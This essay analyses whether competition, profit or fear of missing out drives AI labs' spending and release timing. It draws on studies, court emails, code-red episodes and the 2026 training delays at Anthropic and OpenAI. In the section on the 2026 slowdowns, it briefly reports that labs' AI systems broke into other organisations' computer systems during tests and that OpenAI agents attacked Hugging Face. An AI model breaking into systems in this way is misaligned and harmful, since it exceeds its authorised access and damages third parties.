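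The predictions also depend on why companies copy each other. *How Corporate Governance Affects Mimicking Peers' Financial Decisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study of governance and copying at nearly all publicly listed industrial companies between 1965 and 2014. One theory it tested is that loosely supervised managers copy their competitors to save effort and avoid scrutiny. If so, a founder whom nobody can dismiss might copy more than a hired manager. But if managers copy to protect their jobs, that founder should copy less. Explaining a difference between founders and hired managers would therefore require further evidence.

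### Studies of AI spending so far

Several studies from 2026 link AI to investment, but they mostly report correlations. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, measured how positively American companies spoke about AI on earnings calls. They found that all the growth in listed companies' capital and research spending came from the largest companies that were positive about AI. Companies would show this pattern whether they believed in AGI or just expected a good return on their chips.

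*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures how strongly each company's shares moved with AI news up to September 2025, then looks at what the company spent. Companies whose shares were one standard deviation more sensitive increased their capital spending about 9.6% more, after controlling for industry and other characteristics. Investors may have recognised which companies had good opportunities in AI, in which case the result is weak evidence about motives.

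*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue. According to a notice on PwC Plus, it finds that firms invest about 50% more than would be best for society. Like the contest models discussed earlier, it assumes that firms compete for a prize and works out the consequences, so it can't test whether rivalry is why they spend.

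Experiments avoid the reflection problem because the researchers decide at random who learns about rivals. In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries. They asked each firm what share of similar firms had invested in AI, then told half of them the true figures. Most firms had guessed too low, by an average of 14 percentage points when guessing about firms in their own country. The firms that were told the true figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.33% for the rest.

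This study is the best evidence that companies invest more in AI because others do, although it covers plans rather than actual spending. News about firms in the same country produced the effect, while news about foreign firms made no clear difference. Baumann and colleagues say it is difficult to separate competition from learning, but they found a stronger effect in less concentrated markets, which suggests that competition played some part.

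An earlier experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms gave a different result. Firms that learned how many competitors used advanced technologies became more likely to plan to use robots, but their plans for AI barely changed, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark*. About half of the firms already planned to use AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase. Also, the Italian study measured whether firms would use AI, while the EU study measured how much they would invest in it, and a firm that already uses AI can still decide to spend more.

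*Herding Toward AI* (Godoy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms that followed competitors in acquiring AI skills attracted about $630,000 more in capital investment, provided they were good at absorbing outside knowledge. If this is right, copying competitors may have been in those firms' interests, in which case it wouldn't count as fear of missing out.

The firms in these experiments buy AI, and a furniture maker's decision about whether to pay for a chatbot has little in common with Meta's decision about whether to build another data centre. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used an instrumental variable or an experiment to measure how frontier labs or hyperscalers respond to one another's spending.

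### A few companies and many experts

The shortage of companies is hard to overcome. Leary and Roberts had more than 80,000 yearly observations, but four hyperscalers together publish only 16 quarterly reports a year, and many of those reports respond to the same news. Leary and Roberts also found that companies amplified one another's decisions most in small industries, so this effect may be largest where researchers have the least data. We will probably learn more about the labs from detailed histories of individual decisions than from statistics.

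Asking many experts doesn't solve this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5. "Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks, the two other highest-rated risks.

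On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, meaning harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They thought practical, cost-effective precautions would cut this to about 7%. These estimates don't show how much of the speed competition explains, because the survey defined the risk as competition that leads developers to build and release AI too quickly. The experts were judging how harmful such a race would be. Someone who thought the labs' leaders were mostly pursuing glory could have given the same estimate.

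The panel also had limits, most of which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The experts weren't proven forecasters. Some had volunteered, so the panel may have been more worried than experts in general. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers. When the whole panel chose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most popular choices. The experts also saw one another's reasons, so their final answers weren't 272 independent opinions.

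Expert opinion would be more useful if experts made predictions that could turn out wrong. A survey could ask researchers at several labs how their lab's next release date would change if its closest rival announced a three-month delay. If they predicted that their lab would use the extra time for testing, but the rival announced such a delay and the lab kept its original date, competition with that rival probably wasn't determining the date.

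## What did firms say and do when a rival moved ahead?

Two lawsuits have made public what some executives told one another before they knew how their bets on AI would turn out. The US government's antitrust case against Google produced a Microsoft email from 2019, and Elon Musk's case against OpenAI produced years of emails, texts and private notes. The evidence for most of the other episodes comes from earnings calls, interviews and leaked memos.

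### OpenAI's founders and Google

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI came about essentially because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's.

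Profit explains little of why OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google. They set OpenAI up as a nonprofit, and Altman suggested giving researchers shares in unrelated start-ups so that their gains wouldn't depend on what they built. They wanted to win because of what they believed Google might do with AGI. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, this is high enmity, meaning that a team considers a rival's win very bad, even though there was no commercial prize.

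Rivals' spending also influenced how much funding OpenAI announced. Musk thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, so he proposed announcing $1 billion and offered to cover any shortfall. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI later said that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others. The announced figure was roughly seven times the amount raised, which is a reason to be wary of spending announcements in general.

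Pay is better evidence, because OpenAI spent the money. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000, although Altman told Musk he thought the mission motivated all of them.

Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That rule resembles minimizing the worst possible regret, the mechanism closest to fear of missing out. But he also estimated that DeepMind's chance of building what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. A 10% chance was enough to justify hurrying for someone who expected a disaster if DeepMind won.

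### Why OpenAI turned to investors

In June 2017, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that researchers had learned to run one experiment across hundreds of chips at once, so the smallest cluster that could compete was 10 to 100 times larger than before. A month later, he estimated that one of Google's AI teams had about 100,000 graphics chips. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000.

OpenAI's hurry is better evidence of rivalry's influence than its need for money, because a lab with no rivals would also have needed more chips to build AGI. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to have the best results every year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and neither aim makes sense without competitors.

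Musk and the other founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company, but the talks broke down in September 2017 over how much control he would have. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told him they feared he could become an AGI dictator. They also admitted letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. China came up only briefly. Musk sent round an article about Beijing's AI plan that July and called it "maybe another reason to change course", but they had already begun discussing a for-profit structure.

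In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of staying relevant beside Google without a dramatic change. He said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately, and that humanity's future was in the hands of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Hassabis's name appears in The Tech Emails Files but not in some other copies. Three months later, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In a draft announcement, OpenAI said it had needed to grow much faster than planned because spending on computing power was rising across the field.

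In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, and over the previous three years its founders had told one another why they didn't trust DeepMind.

### What the trial added

Brockman's private notes may be the most revealing evidence in Musk's case, because he wasn't trying to persuade anyone else. In September 2017, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would ruin the founders' ability to choose and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026). Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* (2026) reports that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial.

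The notes show that at least one founder, Brockman, already wanted to get rich when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, but they don't show that this made OpenAI move faster. He might have pushed just as hard for a much smaller stake, and in the same notes he worried about who would control AGI.

In May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had asked for $150 billion in damages and for the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, and the court also dismissed his claim against Microsoft, Fortune (2026) reports. Because the claims were dismissed as late, the court didn't decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission or what their motives were. OpenAI was then valued at $852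 billion and remained on track for a stock-market listing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

Both sides had reasons to present the past selectively. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports OpenAI's view that Musk's real aim was to weaken a competitor of his own lab, xAI. GeekWire, a Seattle news site that reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautions that the exhibits are a partial record chosen to support Musk's claims.

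### Microsoft changes its mind

Microsoft's records show that it turned OpenAI down before it invested. In August 2017, Altman wanted far more computing power to train an AI to play the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, thought the publicity would help but wrote that he wouldn't "take a complete bath to do it". OpenAI went to Google instead.

The following January, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". He also worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff". Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) describes keeping OpenAI away from Amazon as a reason for Microsoft's interest. That may be right, but Scott doubted that this alone was worth what OpenAI was asking.

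In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates on 12 June 2019 that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of the leading labs while they competed at games. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a language model that Google had designed. Google had had the model for at least six months before Microsoft started, so it was a year ahead and had moved on to larger models. Scott was now "very, very worried" and thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

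Six weeks later, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The email became public in April 2024 in the antitrust case against Google, according to OODA Loop (2024). Confino (2024) writes that the exchange prompted Microsoft's AI investment, but Nadella's reply suggests that he had already decided. He copied in the finance chief, Amy Hood, and said the email explained "why I want us to do this". Scott's worry was probably real, and it was also a useful argument for getting the money approved.

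The episode is better evidence of competitive pressure than of fear of missing out, since Scott based his alarm on his own engineers' difficulties. But the deal had also changed since 2018, when OpenAI mainly wanted cheap computing power. In 2019, Microsoft got a stake in the company, a licence to its technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. Hood noted that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Microsoft's cloud revenue. Gates was unconvinced, and Nadella recalls him saying, "you're going to burn this billion dollars", according to Windows Central.

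By January 2023, expected profit was probably enough to justify Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. According to GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony, a memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella said the return could just as easily have been zero. If those were the only two outcomes, and the $92 billion took five years to arrive, a 23% chance of success would have been enough for an expected return of 10% a year. Rivalry also mattered to Nadella. In April 2022, he had written that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

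### Anthropic holds back its first chatbot

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that they wanted to pursue their own vision of how to develop AI safely, with people they trusted. He denied that they had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they opposed selling AI.

Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but didn't release it. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company wrote that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research, and that it was releasing Claude now because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Claude went on sale that month, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

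If this account is right, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, which is hard to explain by either profit or competitive pressure. The decision fits a belief that releasing a striking new product would make other firms hurry. Once OpenAI had released one, holding Claude back could no longer prevent that, and Anthropic was losing customers by waiting.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude could also have less flattering explanations. In 2022, Anthropic was a small research company, and nobody knew how popular a chatbot could become. It may have released Claude because ChatGPT had shown that people would pay for a chatbot. Anthropic also gave its own explanation after ChatGPT had succeeded, when having held back made the company look principled. The delay is stronger evidence than the stated reason because the delay is a fact.

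Anthropic sounded more like its rivals when it addressed investors. In April 2023, the technology site TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". A company can want to avoid starting a race and still want to win one, but the two documents, read separately, would have left very different impressions.

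In a June 2025 copyright ruling, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic, in its early days, had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, though it could have bought copies, to avoid what Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". Downloading them saved time and money, and the ruling doesn't show how much rivals influenced the decision. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion.

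### Google after ChatGPT

Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but hadn't made it generally available. Three weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* relayed that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had "upended" the work of numerous groups. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* reported that the reassigned staff included some from trust and safety.

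Pichai also called in Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for several meetings, as ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* relays. Google then told its teams to add generative AI within months to every service with more than a billion users, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Decoder. It announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023.

A profitable company might hold back such a product until a rival appears. Suppose Google earns 3 cents from the ads beside a search and would earn 1 cent from a chatbot's answer. With no rival, Google loses 2 cents on every question that moves to its chatbot. But if the question would otherwise go to ChatGPT, Google can earn either 1 cent or nothing, so it makes sense to release the chatbot even though Google earns less than it did before. Economists call a company's reluctance to replace its own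 profits the replacement effect, after work by Kenneth Arrow in 1962.

Google had similar technology before and after ChatGPT, so the change in its behaviour is good evidence that a rival affected when it released a product. Google also learned from ChatGPT that people would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, which could have led it to release its own earlier even if it had not feared losing customers. But Fortune (2023) reported in April that Google was alarmed by the possibility that Samsung might replace it as the default search engine on Samsung phones, which put a contract worth $3 billion a year at risk.

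Google may have moved too fast. Bard's first advertisement contained a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the press noticed, though the fall may also have reflected Microsoft's recent unveiling of an AI version of its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". Microsoft presumably thought it could provoke Google into making a mistake.

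Google was much slower to increase its spending. A company can move staff within days, but building data centres takes much longer. Alphabet's capital spending rose only from $31.5 billion in 2022 to $32.3 billion in 2023, although more of it went on computing equipment and less on offices. It then jumped to $52.5 billion in 2024.

The evidence about Google comes from leaks and unnamed sources, and the accounts differ on details. For example, ETCentric writes that Pichai declared the code red, whereas Fortune reports that he denied using the phrase but didn't deny that the code red happened.

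### Bigger budgets after DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Investors feared that if labs could train good models cheaply, they would buy fewer chips. The big American companies raised their spending anyway:

| Company | Capex in 2024 | Plan for 2025, with date announced | Capex in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $83bn | About $105bn (6 February) | About $131bn |
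| Alphabet | $52.5bn | About $75bn (4 February) | $91bn |
| Meta | $39bn | $60–65bn (24 January) | $72bn |

Microsoft had announced on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year to June, and it kept to that plan.

Executives argued that cheaper AI would increase demand. Nadella cited the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Whether total computing use rises in the same way depends on how much more AI customers use when the price falls. If each answer needs half as much computing, the total rises by 50% when people ask for three times as many answers, but falls by a quarter when they ask for only one and a half times as many.

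Nobody could have measured that response in the two weeks between R1's release and Alphabet's announcement. Mark Zuckerberg said on Meta's January earnings call that it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for capital spending, but he kept the company's spending plan. The companies had probably set most of their budgets before they heard of R1. DeepSeek didn't change their minds, but we can tell little from the plans about how they would have responded to good evidence of weak demand. When Alphabet raised its plan to $85 billion that July, it cited strong demand for its cloud services, which fits the profit motive better.

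On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Altman responded to DeepSeek by saying it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Cheap imitation should weaken the race by making a lead worth less, but it also gives a lab less time to earn money from each model, so the lab may need the next one sooner.

### OpenAI's own code red

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to Fortune (2025), he promised to release a new reasoning model the following week, said it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests, and admitted that ChatGPT still needed major improvements. Press reports said OpenAI would delay work on advertising, shopping agents and health agents to concentrate on ChatGPT.

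OpenAI delayed advertising, and so gave up revenue, to defend its position. This is consistent with competitive pressure, but also with a longer-term profit motive, since OpenAI can't show advertisements to users who leave for Gemini. OpenAI also needed to keep investors interested, because it was counting on raising another $100 billion, according to Fortune. Fortune also reported that dozens of its leading researchers had left for Meta or for a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief.

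OpenAI released the promised model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, ten days after the memo, which was too little time to train it from scratch. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped but wasn't the reason the model came out that week. The memo may have changed what staff worked on and brought the release forward a little, but it couldn't have changed how long most of the development took.

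Altman soon said that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than he had feared. The alarm looks excessive in hindsight, but moving staff for six weeks did far less harm than losing ChatGPT's users would have. A sensible executive facing that choice will raise many alarms that turn out to be false.

### Apple spends far less

Apple could have afforded to join its rivals' heavy spending. In its financial year to September 2025, it spent about $90 billion buying back its own shares and only $12.7 billion, about 3% of its revenue, on capital expenditure. Meta's capital expenditure that year was about 36% of its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital expenditure matched Apple's annual figure roughly every three weeks.

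Apple's leaders also felt threatened. Eddy Cue, who runs its services business, testified in the Google antitrust case in May 2025 that "you may not need an iPhone 10 years from now". Three months later, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told staff that AI was as big as the internet and that Apple had to succeed at it, according to Bloomberg. Despite these statements, Apple was not spending as heavily as Meta.

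Apple's finance chief, Luca Maestri, seems to have held spending back. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Cook had approved doubling the budget for AI chips in early 2023, but that Maestri cut the increase to less than half of that. At Microsoft, by contrast, the technologists who were worried had won the argument.

Apple turned to other companies for AI it hadn't built itself. It added ChatGPT to Siri, its voice assistant, in December 2024. In January 2026, it agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. Google had paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser.

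Apple postponed a more capable Siri in March 2025, and by May 2026 it had agreed to pay iPhone owners to settle a case over Siri and other AI features, according to Big Technology. The publication also noted reports that Apple planned to let users choose among outside AI models in iOS 27. But Apple's revenue in the last three months of 2025 rose 16% to a record $143.8 billion, and iPhone sales rose 23%.

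Apple was rich enough to race its rivals but chose not to. That counts against the idea that fear of missing out drives every large technology firm. Apple's choice fits the competitive pressure explanation quite well, because a company that sells phones loses little when a rival has a better model, as long as some rival will sell it one. Apple could buy Gemini cheaply partly because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to supply it. There would have been much less to buy if every company had waited as Apple did.

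### Who the messages were for

Most of these private messages were meant to persuade, so their writers had a reason to exaggerate the threat. Scott's email helped justify a billion-dollar investment. Musk told OpenAI that it was hopelessly behind while arguing that only Tesla, his own company, could fund it well enough to challenge Google. Altman's memo was meant to make staff work harder on ChatGPT, and people inside large companies know that such memos leak. The firms' costly actions, such as OpenAI's overnight pay rises and Anthropic's year without a product, are better evidence.

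A bigger problem is the choice of episodes, because people remember the code reds and forget the times a company didn't react strongly. Court records include a few of those. In 2016, Amazon was OpenAI's main cloud supplier and lost the business to Microsoft after haggling over marketing terms. In 2017, Microsoft let OpenAI take its Dota project to Google. Neither company treated the loss as an emergency, though both later invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

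Altman has said he expects OpenAI to declare a code red once or twice a year. New models have taken the lead on Epoch AI's index far more often than that. Some were OpenAI's own, but rivals must have taken the lead several times without prompting a code red. Counting code reds can also miss constant pressure. A lab that always expects a rival to release something better next month may already be working as fast as it can, and would have no reason to declare a code red when the release comes.

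## What do the slowdowns of 2026 show?

The slowdowns of 2026 show that labs can resist the race to build AI, because two of them slowed down while their rivals kept going. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, and Anthropic put off training its next one.

### From a dropped promise to a delay

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, used to include a promise to pause development if the company's safeguards weren't good enough. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

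The new condition puts competitive pressure in writing. A lab that is far ahead can wait without losing its place, but a lab that is level with its rivals may give them the lead by waiting. The condition is also convenient, because frontier labs are seldom far apart and Anthropic judges its own lead. By June, Anthropic had made a different pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, dismissed this as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep.

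In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). They also wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter fits the view that rivals set the pace, because employees who thought their own lab could easily slow down alone might have written to its chief executive instead. But they may also have petitioned the government because it felt safer than petitioning their employer.

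Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that its AI had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. It paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September. On 28 September, KTVU reports, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

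On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI was speeding up its own development by helping to build the next generation of models, and a more capable version of the OpenAI agents that had attacked the start-up Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

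Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei added that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

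The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat, although he mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Letting in evaluators is harder than agreeing in public, and the labs have given them less access than promised. The blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators haven't received full employee-like access, partly because the labs have intellectual property to hide.

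On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit the pace of development, so a company could follow all of it without delaying any model's training.

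Two statements followed on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law on frontier AI and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own, including delaying the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. WPXI reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with the limits rising as safeguards and human abilities improved.

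### How much did they give up?

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is 6% to 12% of that. Even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, at the doubled speed METR estimated, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks used to.

Anthropic will also make some progress during the delay. It can keep improving the models it already has, and its researchers can keep looking for better training methods. If, for example, better methods triple training efficiency every year, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 13.5% more out of the same chips. A delay also sets training back less if something else would have held it up anyway. If a data centre wasn't going to be ready until late December, moving the start from November to January would delay training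 by only a week or two.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. It still argues that Anthropic moved something, because the company also described the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Moving staff may have been the larger sacrifice, because it could slow the development of new capabilities for longer than six weeks. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment (making AI act in line with human intentions), security and monitoring, mostly from teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Some of this work also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and better security helps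 protect its most valuable product, the model weights, from theft.

Anthropic may have given up more earlier in the year. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. Delaying a finished model by four months is a bigger concession than delaying a model that doesn't exist yet by six weeks. The Mythos delay is also consistent with the February policy, since by Amodei's account Anthropic was ahead at the time.

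The November delay is a harder test of that policy because Anthropic no longer had a clear lead. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index by 19 November. Anthropic therefore appears to have delayed when its own policy would not have required it to.

OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position. It may have, but OpenAI was tied for first on the index two months later. Either the pause was too short to matter much, or OpenAI would have been ahead without it. GPT-6.2 Astra may also have finished most of its training before the pause began.

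### What rivals did meanwhile

| Lab | Held back | Released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Training of its next model, from November to January; general release of new frontier models | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September); Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models in September; GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (by 19 November) |
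| Google | No comparable pause known | Four Gemini 4 models (mid-October to 18 November) |

The Google row comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which presents the four releases as a sign that Google wasn't slowing down. They aren't good evidence that Google sped up. The models differ in size, so the number of releases exaggerates the progress, and Google must have started work on them well before October. Anthropic's rivals could first have read about its delay in the prospectus, which came out on 26 October, three weeks before Google's last release.

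Google's releases show that the slowdown wasn't general. A lab that feared losing customers to Google had as much reason to hurry in November as in August. Anthropic also kept releasing products to its own customers. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Tech Trenches notes that the products that would bring in revenue that quarter arrived on schedule.

A better test will come in 2027, because rivals have only just learned how long Anthropic plans to wait. If Google and OpenAI bring their next training runs forward, they are treating the delay as a chance to get ahead. If they keep their current schedules, Anthropic's pace probably didn't determine theirs.

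### Did the stock-market flotation change Anthropic's conduct?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to WPXI. Eleven days later, Amodei announced the delay. The timing doesn't prove either that the company became cautious once it had investors' money or that it was performing for its new shareholders.

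The order of events doesn't support either conclusion. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it had recently decided to delay training a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. It therefore made the decision before the flotation and told buyers about it when doing so might have lowered the price.

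The flotation may have changed how Anthropic talked about the delay. The company described it as a risk in October and as an example for the industry in November. American securities rules discourage companies from promoting themselves while they sell shares, and this might be part of why Amodei waited until November.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. The rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay, since anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about it. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy.

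Eleven days is too short to judge how public ownership affects a company. The new money could make a delay easier to afford, or it could pay for more chips. Shareholders can now sue if Anthropic misleads them about its plans, so a false claim about the delay is riskier than before. They can also punish the company if it falls behind. In January, Anthropic will decide whether to begin training, its first such decision as a listed company.

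### What each explanation predicted

The pauses rule out the strongest version of the race explanation, in which a lab that slows down alone can no longer compete. Both labs slowed down and were still at the top of the index afterwards. Weaker versions could still be true, because the pauses were short, research continued, and both labs asked for rules that would bind their rivals.

The clearest sign of competitive pressure is that Anthropic wants Congress to require a longer delay of everyone than it has adopted on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days.

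The real difference would be smaller. According to *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, from the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, the law would apply only to models much more capable than earlier ones. A lab could also use its older models for research while it waited. Still, accepting a longer wait when rivals have to wait too is what we would expect from a company under competitive pressure. In Gan's model, one lab that nearly stops its research achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

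The profit motive can also explain a six-week delay. Suppose the next model will bring in $30 billion a year after running costs. A six-week delay would then cost about $3.5 billion. The flotation valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). An accident or theft that cut that value by a tenth would cost $150 billion, so the delay would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a loss by 2.3 percentage points. The profit motive doesn't explain as easily why Amodei wants the law to restrict his own company for much longer, unless he expects the restrictions to hurt his rivals more.

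If fear of missing out drives the labs, they should slow down together. Anthropic's delay while Google was releasing one model after another is evidence against that explanation, at least for Anthropic.

Amodei seems to want AI to develop more slowly than it does now, but not to stop, even if he could be sure that nobody else would continue. In January, he said he would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too. In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits would be great, and he believed it could be built safely. If every country and company stopped, the first reason would disappear, but his beliefs about AI's benefits and safety would still be reasons to continue.

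He may have had a short pause in mind in January and an indefinite one in November, in which case he hasn't changed his view. Zvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone, and presumes he would say no. His answer would help distinguish between the explanations, because a leader who hurries only because of his rivals should say yes.

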